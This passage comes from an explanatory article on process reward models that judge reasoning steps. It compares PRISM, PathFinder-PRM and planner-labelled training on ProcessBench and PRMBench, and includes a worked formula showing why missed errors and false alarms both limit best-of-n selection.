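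It is less certain that unbalanced labels caused the original bias. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on a large synthetic set that isn't public, so the 73.1 percent from PRM800K doesn't describe its labels. Balancing the labels also did little to correct the bias. After standard training on equal numbers of good and bad steps, the PRM still approved 67.3 percent of wrong steps, down from 69.3 percent. Training on the same data arranged in pairs lowered this to 61.8 percent.

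PRISM's results on ProcessBench are weaker. On the benchmark's OlympiadBench problems, three rounds of PRISM training raised the share of errors the detector located from 54.6 to 58.5 percent, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 85.5 to 72.6 percent, and F1 from 66.7 to 64.8. On grade-school problems, F1 rose by 0.6. PRMBench may also favor PRISM, because both draw on PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli excluded PRMs trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench comparison for this reason.

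### Are misses worse than false alarms?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that approving bad reasoning does more harm than rejecting good reasoning. Suppose a detector approves or rejects whole solutions, and a system picks one of the approved solutions from a very large number of attempts. If the detector approves every right solution, the chance of picking a right one is

p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

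where p is the share of attempts that are right and m is the share of wrong attempts that the detector approves. With p = 0.3 and m = 0.2, the chance is 68 percent. With m = 0.4, it is 52 percent, and more attempts won't raise it. If the detector never approves a wrong solution, false alarms only mean that the system needs more attempts to find a right one.

The second half of the argument holds only for a detector with no misses. If the detector also rejects a share f of the right solutions, the formula becomes

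p × (1 − f) / (p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × m)

If the detector approves 20 percent of wrong solutions (m = 0.2) and rejects half of the right ones (f = 0.5), the chance is again 52 percent. Rejecting half of the right solutions lowers the chance here as much as approving twice as many wrong ones. Every real PRM misses some errors, so its false alarms also limit the result. PRISM still improves the ratio that matters in this formula, m / (1 − f), lowering it from 0.72 to 0.54, at least for single steps.

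### Teaching a PRM to name the error first

Most PRMs learn one label per step. Pala and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter detector, PathFinder-PRM, to answer three questions about each step:

1. Does the step contain a mathematical error? This covers arithmetic slips, misapplied formulas and invalid implications.
2. Does it contain a consistency error? This is a conflict with the problem, an earlier step or a constraint.
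3. Given those two answers, is the step correct and a good move toward the solution?

The PRM answers the first two questions at the same time, so neither answer affects the other. The score is its confidence in a "yes" to the third. In the shop problem, 24 × 17 = 418 should fail the first question. A solution to the egg problem that finds 9 eggs left and then uses 6 should fail the second.

Most of the roughly 400,000 training samples come from PRM800K. Its annotators marked which steps were wrong but didn't sort them into these types, so Pala and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter language model to do so. They discarded cases in which the model found no error in a step that the annotators had marked as wrong.

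They also trained two simpler versions. One replaces the first two questions with a single general question about errors, and the other keeps only the third question. The table gives PRMScores on PRMBench.

| Error category | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PathFinder-PRM | One general error question | Third question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 49.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Circular logic | 55.1 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 66.4 |
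| Missing condition | 57.6 | 61.7 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Domain inconsistency | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| Step contradiction | 67.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Deception | 69.1 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| False statement | 71.8 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Confident hallucination | 78.5 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Overall | 65.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 64.9 |

PathFinder-PRM beats the Qwen detector by 10.7 points on circular logic and 4.1 on missing conditions, but naming the error type explains little of this lead. Splitting the general error question in two added only 0.4 points overall and lowered the score for contradictions, the category that a consistency question should help most. The split helped more on ProcessBench, where it raised the average from 67.0 to 69.5.

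Separating errors from usefulness made a bigger difference. PRM800K has a neutral label for steps that are true but unhelpful, and the third question counts these steps as failures. The version trained on that question alone is the best of the four on redundancy, at 57.9, but is well behind PathFinder-PRM on contradictions and false statements. It probably learned to treat wrong and unhelpful steps alike, whereas the other questions separate them.

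Comparing two PRMs gives better evidence on redundancy than the medical results do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K started from the same base model as the third-question version and also learned from PRM800K, but its training counted neutral steps as correct. It scores 48.6 on redundancy, 47.8 on circular logic and 52.9 on missing conditions. When Pala and colleagues trained the third-question version on PRM800K data alone, it scored 58.9, 66.7 and 60.2. The two training setups differ in other ways, so the treatment of neutral steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, PRMs may miss many errors in these categories because their training counts true but useless steps as correct.

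### Training on planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (April 2026) used a program called a planner to score moves in puzzles and transport problems, then turned the scores into training labels. They generated nearly a million labeled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven settings. They kept one setting, Rooms, out of training and trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on the rest.

| Test | Before | After |
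|---|---|---|
| Planning problems: first wrong step located (percent) | 32.5 | 99.1 |
| Rooms, not in training: first wrong step located (percent) | 9.5 | 83.1 |
| ProcessBench, average F1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Logic problems in MR-Ben, a set covering several subjects, F1 | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| PRMBench, redundancy and circular logic | 52.1 | 55.3 |
| PRMBench, false, contradictory, misapplied or overconfident statements | 71.0 | 72.3 |

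The result for Rooms shows that the PRM learned more than the rules of the puzzles it had seen. It also accepted 98.9 percent of the correct chains there, so its high detection rate didn't come from flagging everything. The effect on ordinary mathematics was slight.

For PRMBench's remaining group, which includes missing conditions and deception, the published score falls from 75.5 to 60.2. Most of that drop probably comes from averaging the scores over different categories. The 75.5 includes the category without errors, in which the original PRM scored 99.7. Without that category, the earlier score would be 63.4. A real fall of about 3 points would also fit better with the overall score, which rose from 65.5 to 67.5.

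Planning data helped much more when the other labels were poor. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench, and adding the planning data raised this to 44.0. On the Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the share of errors located rose from 4.0 to 13.6 percent, while the share of correct solutions passed fell from 96.7 to 79.7 percent. So part of the benefit came from making an overly lenient PRM flag more steps. The comparison doesn't rule out that adding a million steps of any other kind would have helped too.

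Pisano and Navigli read 100 cases from several benchmarks and found that PRMs trained on the planner's labels more reliably flagged invalid assumptions, inappropriate simplifications and constraints that the problem didn't justify. They suggest, plausibly, that checking whether each move is allowed carries over to checking whether a step's conditions hold. Their reading gives no detection rate for wrong plans, so it doesn't show whether the planner's labels fix the failure to catch them.

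The training data also contain few dead ends, which are the moves most like a wrong plan, because most of the puzzles remain solvable after almost any move. A PRM could do very well on these problems mainly by recognizing illegal moves. That might not help it catch a mistake like averaging a cyclist's two speeds, which breaks no rule of arithmetic.
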